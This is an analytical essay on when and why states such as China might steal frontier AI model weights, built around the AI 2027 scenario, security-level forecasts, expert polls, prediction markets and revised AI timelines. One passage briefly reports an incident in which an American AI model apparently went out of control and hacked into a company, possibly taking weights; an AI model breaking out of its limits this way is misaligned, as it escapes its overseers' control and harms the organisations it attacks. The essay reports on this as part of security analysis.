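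Finally, Patel suggested that China would soon make the same discoveries by itself, as rival inventors often have. He asked why Chinese researchers couldn't think of the big idea if it was simple enough to write on a napkin. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner said, and cited Germany's wartime nuclear program, which wrongly ruled out graphite as a reactor material while American physicists kept their better measurements secret. One example doesn't show that such mistakes are common. His better reply was that even a six-month lead could be decisive once AI was improving ten times faster, but that would convince only someone who already accepts premise 2.

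Aschenbrenner also worried about Russia, Iran and North Korea. The size of the lead hardly matters to a government that only wants to use a stolen model for weapons work.

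## The AI 2027 scenario: theft in February 2027

Aschenbrenner did not say when China's leaders would decide that AI deserved their largest operations. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, gives dates. It reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027. In the scenario, China's leader commits to the AI race in mid-2026, and Chinese spies and hackers steal the best American model in February 2027.

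The companies are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading AI company in the United States, with its competitors three to nine months behind, and DeepCent is the leading one in China. OpenBrain calls its successive models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

### How the authors got to 2027

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. The scenario draws on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments and companies), and feedback from over 100 people. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. They split in October 2027, after the theft, so the theft happens in both.

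When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the other 50% over the following decades. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029.

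The date of the theft partly reflects what one forecaster, Kokotajlo, expected in early 2024. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes.

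AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through the end of 2026, a period it projects mostly by extending straight lines. In the scenario, AI starts to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and AI 2027 says that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted. The theft happens in the second month of this less certain period.

### The numbers behind each step

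In early 2026, Agent-1 lets OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster. A year earlier, the worst a thief could do was take algorithmic secrets. Now China could speed up its research by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1. OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees and only SL2 security. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, about 5% of the staff work on security, but they mostly can't implement policies that would slow research.

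The 50% figure looks high. Dean, who wrote the security supplement, estimates that DeepCent's own AI already speeds up its algorithmic progress by 15% at the end of 2025, and going from 1.15 to 1.5 times normal speed is a gain of only about 30%. AI 2027 also attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't supply.

By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but hawks in the party convince him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He begins to nationalize AI research, makes companies share their methods, and sends over 80% of new AI chips to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear plant. Chinese intelligence agencies, which have been collecting algorithmic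 secrets all along, step up their plans to steal weights. They expect to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. The leadership has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 designs and runs experiments nearly as well as the top human experts, but it judges which experiments are worth running only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain doesn't release it. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know what it can do, and several of them are spies.

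In February the company shows Agent-2 to the government, which is most interested in its hacking ability. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, but the President only adds some security requirements to a contract. China's leaders order the theft, and it succeeds. Dean estimates that DeepCent's own models were speeding up its research by 50% at the end of 2026, so going from 1.5 to 3 times the pace without AI doubles its research speed. By that measure, Agent-2 is worth about three times as much to China as Agent-1 was a year earlier.

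Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and hadn't infiltrated the right places. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

The theft doesn't keep China level for long. By August 2027, China is further behind in algorithmic progress than it was before the theft, mainly because it lacks chips. DeepCent is then only two months behind OpenBrain, which fits the description of China maintaining "near-parity" in *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten. But OpenBrain's research is running at 25 times normal speed, up from 10 times in June, while DeepCent's is running at 10 times. In those two months OpenBrain makes between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, compared with about nine months for the six-month gap of mid-2026.

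### What China was waiting for

Aschenbrenner's capability condition was a model that could fully do an AI researcher's job. In *AI 2027*, China acts before any model meets that condition. Agent-2 still needs people to direct it, and OpenBrain doesn't fully automate coding until March or build an AI better than any human researcher until around August. Lifland told AXRP that China steals the weights because OpenBrain's models are getting close to fully automating coding. If a large speedup in AI research is enough of a motive, a government would attempt the theft several months sooner than if it waited for a model that could fully do a researcher's job.

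The scenario is less clear about whether the theft is a top-priority operation in RAND's sense. China's leaders order it themselves, so Agent-2 is a high priority for them. But the footnotes to *AI 2027* describe an OC5 effort as a more intensive operation that China could still mount later. China may not need one in February, because OpenBrain has only SL3 security then, which isn't meant to stop even a standard state operation.

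### Dean's security forecast

To "robustly defend" its weights in Dean's sense, a company only has to stop thefts that take under two months, so it can reach a security level just by making theft take at least that long. Dean also requires the defense to succeed only 95% of the time. At that rate, a state that made six independent attempts in a year would have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once.

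Dean gives separate levels for algorithmic secrets. A company passes if it keeps an attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important from the past month. Employees have privileged access if they can see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes, and Dean counts them as compromised if they are leaking to the other side, willingly or under pressure.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
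|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised staff among them | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

(Dean's text puts OpenBrain's last step on secrets in 2028, slightly later than the table.)

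The estimate of how many OpenBrain staff are spies starts from a rate of 0.5%, which Dean says roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. The rate rises to 1% in 2026 as intelligence services take more interest in AI. OpenBrain then cuts most people off from its secrets, and the last spy loses access in August 2027.

The comparison is loose. It can count only spies who were eventually identified, so the true wartime rate may have been higher. Also, well-known atomic spies such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were communist sympathizers who offered their help, while the scenario's spies are often people whom China has coerced, for example through family members there. The two kinds of recruitment may not succeed equally often.

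The exact share of spies hardly matters for 2026, because with 2,000 people knowing the secrets, even a tenth of the estimated rate would leave at least one spy. It becomes important only after that number is cut to 200, when a rate of 0.5% means one spy and 0.05% most likely means none.

Dean expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to raise the security of model weights from level 3 to level 5. Nevo's proposal allows two to three years, partly because the two define level 5 differently. Dean's level 5 means holding off the best attackers for two months at a time, while RAND's top-priority operations last years. Dean's forecast also includes AI with superhuman security skills by 2027, which defenders could use. The 12-month estimate is partly a judgment based on a small workshop poll. It also assumes that AI is helping with almost everything, so it doesn't apply to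 forecasts of slower AI progress.

### What the date depends on

The theft in February 2027 depends on China being far enough behind to want the model. AI 2027 bases China's six-month lag on DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, and assumes that OpenAI had probably had something as good for some months before that. This is sensible, but it means that five of the six months are an inference about what OpenAI had in private. If the true lag were one month, a theft would gain China much less and might not be worth the retaliation. The lag also has to persist while Chinese spies send home OpenBrain's secrets, which AI 2027 explains by China's lack of chips and its weaker models for helping with research.

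AI 2027 can extrapolate a trend in computing power, but no trend shows when China's General Secretary will start listening to the hawks, so that date is an assumption without quantitative support. Co-author Alexander's summary has China recognizing the importance of AI in early 2027, half a year later than in the scenario. The difference may not change much in the story, because Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and the leaders only have to order the theft. A government that recognizes the importance of AI late and has not prepared in this way ends up in Russia's position.

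The third assumption is that American companies tighten security too late. According to Dean, they have less to protect in 2025 because DeepSeek's free models are close to the frontier, and broad access to the weights helps their researchers work. OpenBrain's lead becomes worth guarding only in 2026, once its models speed up research, and the government intervenes forcefully only after the theft. DeepCent tightens security faster, mainly because China fears American sabotage.

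Even on Dean's short lead time, OpenBrain could hardly have been ready for a top-priority operation by February 2027, but it could have done a lot to prevent the theft in the scenario. By May, OpenBrain has closed many of its data centers' fast outside connections, so stealing the weights would take more than three months. This slows its research fairly little. If it had done this in December, China couldn't have taken Agent-2 in February in the same way. The scenario therefore depends on OpenBrain accepting the slowdown after a theft but not two months before one. Companies often behave like that, but this is a weak reason to place the theft in a particular month.

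Critics have also objected to the scenario's assumption of a single leading company. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is very wrong to put the other American companies three or more months behind, because the leading developers are close together. Lifland now agrees that a close race is more likely, and told AXRP that the assumption dates from early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. A close race would make espionage easier, because a thief could choose whichever of three or four companies had the weakest security, and could still target the others if one noticed a theft and tightened its security.

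### One theft or several?

China steals only Agent-2, although OpenBrain builds two better models in the following seven months. One of the authors has said this was a toss-up when they wrote the story. They chose a single theft partly because OpenBrain and the government can quickly make a second theft harder and slower, and partly because China is then only two or three months behind and has less to gain.

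These two reasons are stronger together. Suppose China needs three months to steal Agent-3. By the time it finishes, OpenBrain has made three more months of progress. If DeepCent has stayed two months behind OpenBrain through its own work, it already has a better model than the stolen one. The theft is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the lag, or if DeepCent is falling behind quickly. DeepCent is falling behind quickly by August, when some Chinese officials propose another theft and others want to move against Taiwan.

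In the scenario, a top-priority operation might get around the restrictions, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect one in advance. This is one of the scenario's more optimistic assumptions, because advanced intrusions usually go unnoticed for a long time.

A researcher who had commented on the scenario before publication later came to doubt that China would steal only once. The delay depends on the size of the file, and Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes. Since then, developers had moved toward smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Better compression also seemed possible. The researcher's best guess was that China would steal again, taking the results of this later training from Agent-3 or Agent-4 and probably the full weights too, though a single theft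 still seemed possible but less likely. In the example above, a file a third of the size would arrive in one month instead of three, and China would gain a month on OpenBrain instead of losing one.

DeepCent can't train on answers from Agent-2 or the full Agent-3, because OpenBrain keeps both models to itself and sells only a weaker version, Agent-3-mini, from July. With access to those answers, this kind of training, called distillation, might also have made a second theft unnecessary.

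The number of thefts also depends on whether anyone notices the first. In the scenario, OpenBrain detects the theft the same morning and tells the White House. Participants in one of Dean's workshops gave slightly less than even odds that the American government would learn of such a theft within a month. If nobody had noticed, OpenBrain would have had much less reason to strengthen its security, and China could have stolen Agent-3 as well in the spring.

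### How likely is the whole story?

AI 2027 describes events month by month, so its parts have to fit together. It can't have China steal a model before OpenBrain has built it, or let OpenBrain reach SL5 without saying who paid for the work and how long it took. The format also shows connections that separate forecasts miss. On Dean's lead time, for example, OpenBrain's weights become safe from the best attackers in December 2027, the same month it builds superintelligence, so the protection would come too late for every model that led up to it.

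But a coherent scenario can still be improbable. Suppose the theft requires AI to speed up research this much by early 2027, China's leader to be convinced in time, his government to choose theft, OpenBrain to have weak defenses, and the operation to succeed. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff studied the models behind AI 2027 before publication, expected the research speedup to come later than AI 2027 does, because of bottlenecks in research, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention.

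A theft is more likely than this particular story because it could happen in other ways. China might steal from one of OpenBrain's competitors, steal without nationalizing anything, or succeed on a second try in June. Lifland made a related point to AXRP about dramatic events. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include an event with a 3% chance of happening each month, yet over two years that event is slightly more likely than not to happen. A writer who wants a realistic number of such events has to assign each one to a month, even though that month will almost certainly be wrong.

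So February 2027 is better read as one date in a longer period when OpenBrain is at risk of theft. In the scenario, that period runs from about mid-2026, when China's leaders start to care about AI and OpenBrain has only SL3 security, to May 2027, when OpenBrain's security is good enough to make theft slow. If AI progress in 2027 were five times slower, the period would probably last much longer, because OpenBrain would have less reason to hurry and less help from AI in securing its systems.

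## Polls, prediction markets and changing estimates of AI progress

For the AI 2027 scenario's security forecast, Dean supplemented the team's own judgment with anonymous polls of security professionals about theft, spies and SL5, held at two sessions in the winter of 2024–25. Prediction markets provide a few more numbers. Neither the polls nor the markets tie their dates to a particular speed of AI progress, whereas the AI 2027 team moves the scenario's date whenever it changes its mind about how fast AI is improving.

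### The workshop polls

The first session was a workshop at FAR.Labs in Berkeley on November 16, 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 responded to three statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company" before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will successfully put SL5 in place for its weights unless the law pushes it to and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
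| If the government made AI security its first defense priority in the next six years, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier AI effort could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 78% in the first row is the share of participants who thought a theft was more likely than not, not the probability they gave it. Someone who agreed with the statement could have put the chance at 55% or at 100%.

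The published results describe the participants only as security professionals, so it's unclear whether any of them had seen classified evidence about foreign operations. People who attend a Saturday workshop on AI security in Berkeley probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues do. The statement also doesn't specify a country, a year before 2030, or how capable AI will be. It doesn't mention priority either, so an ordinary operation might be enough to make it true.

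Ten people took part in the second session, a video call on January 23, 2025. (Dean gives a response rate of 90%, so there may have been only nine answers.) This time they gave probabilities:

- 51% that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected people to avoid this. For a Chinese project they said 32%.
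- 47% that the American government would learn within a month of a state's theft of frontier weights in 2027.
- 33% that if it found out China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on a set of hacking problems, it would intervene urgently to bring security to SL5 within six months.
- 41.5% that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data center project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028.

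The first figure roughly agrees with Dean's estimate of how common spies are. If each researcher has the same independent chance of being compromised, a 51% chance of at least one among 200 implies about 0.36% per person. Dean's 0.5% estimate would make that 51% chance 63%.

Multiplying the second and third figures gives about a 15% chance that the government would both notice a theft within a month and respond with an urgent push to SL5. This is more pessimistic than the AI 2027 scenario, in which the government does notice and a slower push takes about 12 months.

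Dean raised the detection and data center estimates because, in the scenario, AI advances quickly and the government gets more involved. The adjustments are reasonable given those premises, but they mean the polls don't independently support the scenario's dates. A forecast that assumes slower AI progress would also need to undo the adjustments.

### What people bet on

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. In December 2025, its market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50% with three traders. The deadline is January 1, 2030. There seems to be no matching market for China, although China is the thief in most of the forecasts.

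Manifold markets usually open at 50%, so that price may mean only that hardly anyone had traded. Traders also have little incentive to correct a bad price, because someone who thought the right probability was 10% would have to tie up play money for four years to collect a small profit.

The wording is a bigger problem because a theft counts only if it becomes public, with Russia named, before 2030. If a Russian theft had a 50% chance of meeting that condition, a price of 50% would imply that the theft was certain. If the chance were 20%, the price shouldn't go above 20% even if everyone knew a theft was coming. Most such attacks seem to stay secret, so 50% is hard to defend as an estimate.

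The rules also exclude thefts that a government attributes to unnamed "state-sponsored actors", and thefts of code or designs without the weights. But a theft by a sophisticated group of Russian criminals would count even if no official had ordered it. A yes resolution therefore wouldn't necessarily show that the Russian state wanted weights, and the market could resolve to no even if the state had stolen them.

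More people have traded on whether a company will admit to a theft. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* stood at 41% with 36 traders. It pays out if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it believes a cyberattack took the weights of a proprietary model. Two traders, apparently bots, bet against this and posted their own estimates of 18% and about 25%. One of them argued that an attack would have to succeed, take weights rather than code or documents, and then be announced by the company. This seems right, since if companies disclosed half of such thefts in time, 41% would imply an 82% chance of a theft in a little over seven months. The same trader also cited AI 2027, which puts the theft in 2027, as a reason to doubt one in 2026, so at least some of the betting is not an independent check on that scenario.

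Metaculus forecasters submit probabilities without betting. A broader question there, *Will the model weights of any AI system*, is whether weights from a frontier lab will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030, so an angry employee posting a model online would count. In December 2024, it stood at 65% with six forecasters.

The thief may also be an AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as an American model going out of control and hacking into an American company. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* asks whether the AI took any OpenAI weights. In September 2026, its 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. It had almost five times as many forecasters as the Russian question had traders, but it does not concern states.

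### How the coding forecasts moved

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 one month before OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and Lifland now forecast a similar milestone, the automated coder. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

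The table gives median forecasts. The April 2025 forecasts and all of FutureSearch's are for the superhuman coder. The other later forecasts are for the automated coder unless marked otherwise.

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | about 2028 | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | before 2032 | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
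| Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | end of 2029 (AGI) | – | – |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2032 | 2031 | – |

During 2025, the forecasters who had worked with FutureSearch pushed their estimates later, closer to FutureSearch's own. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their estimates earlier again, and FutureSearch moved its estimate a year earlier, closer to theirs.

Kokotajlo (2026) explained the April revision mainly by changes in his estimates about the time horizon. This is the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task can be, in time taken by skilled people, for a model to succeed at a given rate. Kokotajlo had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had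 impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A third of his 18-month revision could therefore come from his impression of one model.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes another method the team had found by August. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the team assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

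The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for coding uplift. Anthropic staff put it at 4 in an April survey, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. With everything else the same, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. Much of the disagreement about when AI will automate coding therefore comes from disagreement about how useful it is today.

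The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index of test scores since October 2025, up from about 15. METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

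Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 by that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, and a company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

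Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they have gone slightly too far. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that people should have updated their estimates months earlier, since METR had largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them.

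### Moving the theft

If the theft always comes one month before the coder, Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 implies a theft in about May 2028, and Lifland's median of mid-2030 implies one in about May 2030. Their August medians imply October 2027 and December 2029. FutureSearch's estimate of 2031 implies late 2030 or 2031.

Another way to adjust the date is to compare real progress with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the theft happens 22 months after publication. At 65% speed it would happen after 34 months, in February 2028, and at 75% after 29 months, in September 2027.

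The 65% figure averaged very different measures and, as Second Thoughts pointed out, mostly reflected things like test scores and data center construction. In AI 2027, China wants Agent-2 because it speeds up AI research, so that speedup matters most for dating the theft. It was at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, which the average obscured. If METR is right, it had overtaken the scenario by November.

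The uncertainty around these medians is also large. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Subtracting a month from his median therefore gives a date that looks more exact than it is, since his forecast is compatible with a theft in mid-2027 or with no reason for one for decades.

The calculation also assumes that China's leaders become interested in AI on the same schedule as AI improves. They could become interested much earlier. If the coder slips from 2027 to 2030, Chinese intelligence has three more years to recruit employees, and a striking public demonstration in 2028 might persuade the leadership long before any company can do without its engineers. They could also become interested late. In March 2026, the 61 traders in Manifold's market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late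 2026* expected the commercial part of the scenario to be roughly on schedule, but not the Chinese part. They gave 70% to the scenario's revenue figure for OpenBrain and only 9% to China nationalizing AI research.

FutureSearch saw little sign of China in the year after AI 2027 came out, and took this as evidence against China having a major role. This inference is reasonable for policies China would have to announce, but much weaker for espionage, which China would try to hide.

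China's motive to steal American models also depends on how good its own models are. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gives a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model will match the general capability level of Anthropic's Fable, a closed American model. If the gap closes, theft becomes less attractive even as American models keep improving.

The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 security to be available by 2028 or 2029. If it succeeds and a company adopts SL5, a thief trying to steal an AI coder in 2030 will face defenses that didn't exist in 2027. A three-year delay in AI progress could then prevent the theft rather than just postpone it.

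But extra time helps only if companies use it to improve security. Hashim's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* cites Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who called the measures needed to stop states from stealing weights "extreme" and doubted that a company could adopt them soon and still develop AI quickly. A company that believes this may put off security for as long as it is racing, whether the coder is one year away or four.

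When forecasts of AI progress move earlier, as they did in November, security has almost no chance to keep up. Companies cannot build an SL5 data center any faster because a forecast has moved from 2029 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights too.

### Which capability conditions AI has met

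AI has met the hacking condition by almost any standard. FutureSearch reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack, and gave only about 40 organizations access to it. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates that in early December, American agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz took this as a reminder that AI will crack things nobody was thinking about. Intelligence agencies break codes, so the weights of a model that helps them do it would be very valuable to them.

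This condition can lapse, though. The head of the Anthropic team that tested Mythos expected competitors to have similar abilities within six to eighteen months, or by October 2027 at the latest. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had been able to compromise the Firefox browser. A government that can get a good enough hacking model at home doesn't need to steal one, so Mythos's hacking ability alone may justify a top-priority operation for only a short time.

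The automated coder is harder to judge, because AI is now extremely good at some software work and much worse at the rest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, models can handle tasks about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. For tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, it puts the limit at only a third to a half as long as on those tests, so the two kinds of work differ by a factor of 40 to 60. While the gap is that wide, a company has good reason to keep its engineers.

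AI hasn't met Aschenbrenner's condition, a model that can fully do an AI researcher's job. Even Lifland and colleagues, who are more bullish than Mowshowitz, put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their forecasting model gives some reason to think an ordinary researcher's job is closer. In the median run among those that match METR's estimate, AI's research judgment had already reached a median researcher's by September 2026. They infer this from the pace of progress, not from testing any AI model.

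AI research is speeding up, if METR's study of Anthropic is right. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute can't explain the speedup, but according to 凤凰网, the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. METR also stressed that its 80% figure was a very uncertain guess, so people may have contributed more to the speedup than it suggests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

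Research can speed up this much before AI can replace researchers. A model that can't do the whole job may still run experiments, fix code and save a good researcher months of work. Stealing such a model most benefits a government that already has good researchers, which most governments other than China lack.

In AI 2027, a large speedup of this kind, without full automation, is enough to motivate China to steal Agent-2. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR's central estimate is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. November 2026 would then correspond to April 2027 in the story, two months after the theft. If the low end of METR's range is right, AI is speeding up progress by less than 10%, and the speedup that motivates the theft is still some way off. On the central estimate, China already had the scenario's motive some time before November 2026, but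 it was uncertain whether anyone in Beijing had reached the same conclusion.

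## Why a state would steal now, wait or use other means

Even a government that understands the value of a frontier model has to decide whether and when to steal it. That decision depends on how much the weights would add to what the country already has, how likely the theft is to succeed, how much the operation would cost, and what would happen if the victim found out.

In a hypothetical case, a stolen model would be worth $5 billion to China. A standard operation costing $10 million has a 70% chance of getting it, and there is a 50% chance that the United States finds out. The expected gain is about $3.5 billion, so the theft is worthwhile unless exposure would cost China more than about $7 billion. If only a top-priority operation would work, China could spend the full $1 billion and still make a large net gain.

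If China had its own model that was nearly as good, the stolen one would add only $100 million in value, and a top-priority operation would lose money. A standard operation would make sense only if exposure cost less than about $120 million, and a modest round of sanctions could cost more than that.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts in its discussions of AI and cyber risk thought companies' security lagged behind the growing strategic value of their model weights. But a model's value to its owner is a poor guide to its value to a state that steals it, because that state may have few chips, no AI industry or a different use for the model.

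### What different states would want

Catching up in AI is mainly a motive for China. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is internally using a model that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model, get the same speedup and perhaps overtake OpenAI. Banerjee thinks a model that doesn't speed up AI research may be much less worth stealing. Russia would get little from a research speedup. In AI 2027, Russian spies routinely take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AGI project that could use them.

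More countries have military and hacking motives for stealing models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, notes that the Chinese military already uses open American models and would probably use stolen ones. It also predicts that stolen models would help Chinese hackers find unknown flaws in American infrastructure. In an April 2026 article summarized by Trivium China (2026), China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown its "tremendous impact" on future warfare.

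Russia could use a hacking model without having an AI industry, since a few hundred copies looking for software flaws need far fewer chips than a research program. So could North Korea, whose hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the government. A model that finds flaws in financial software could earn back the cost of stealing it within weeks. But North Korea can also download Chinese models for free, so an American model is worth stealing only if it can break into systems that the free ones can't.

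A state could also sell the weights it steals. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would sell for much if free models are only a couple of months behind. A $100 million sale would cover the cost of a standard operation ten times over, but only a tenth of the cost of the largest top-priority one. Russia probably couldn't make money by offering the model to the public, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price and OpenAI could respond by releasing something better.

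A state might also want to study a system that its rival relies on. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) compares this to Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers read enough of the traffic to infer German plans, while German commanders kept trusting their messages. Similarly, a state with a copy of a model that American officers consult could test in private what the model advises in a crisis and what misleads it. The state would need the model its rival uses, which need not be the best in the world, so no free model could take its place. The theft would have to stay secret, because the victim could switch to another model.

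### Now or next year

Suppose China can try only once to steal a model from an American company, because the company would tighten its security afterward. An attempt today would have a 70% chance of getting a model worth 1 unit, while next year's model will be worth 3. Acting now has an expected value of 0.7. Waiting has an expected value of three times next year's chance of success, so it is better only if that chance is above about 23%.

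| Next year's chance of success | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | Wait |
| 40% | 1.2 | Wait |
| 23% | 0.7 | About equal |
| 10% | 0.3 | Act now |

So China should wait unless the company's new security cuts the chance of a successful theft by more than two thirds. More generally, waiting is better if the model's value grows by a larger factor than the chance of success shrinks.

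In AI 2027, China gains about a threefold increase by waiting from early 2026 to early 2027 to steal Agent-2. Waiting looks sensible in that scenario because OpenBrain's security only improves from SL2 to SL3 in the meantime.

A company's plan to become much more secure can give a state reason to attack sooner. Suppose the model's value triples every year, from 1 to 3 to 9. If China's chance of success falls slowly, from 70% to 60% to 50%, the expected values are 0.7, 1.8 and 4.5, and China should wait for the third year. But if the company will move its best models into an SL5 facility at the start of the third year, China's chance that year might be only 5%. The expected value for that year then falls to 0.45, and China should attack in the second year. If the facility will be ready a year earlier, China should attack now.

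The SL5 Task Force has publicly named 2028 or 2029 as its target, which tells a foreign government roughly how long it has to steal a model before security improves. Better security can still be worthwhile, since the facility in the example reduces China's expected gain from 4.5 to 1.8 even though the attack comes sooner. But companies have a reason to be vague about their schedules, so that a government doesn't know when it would need to act.

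The value of waiting also depends on China's own progress. The 3 in the example is what next year's American model would add to the models China has by then. If Chinese companies are about to catch up, that model might add less than today's model adds now, and China should steal now or not at all. If they are falling behind, China has more reason to wait. A narrowing gap therefore makes a theft less likely overall, but not necessarily later.

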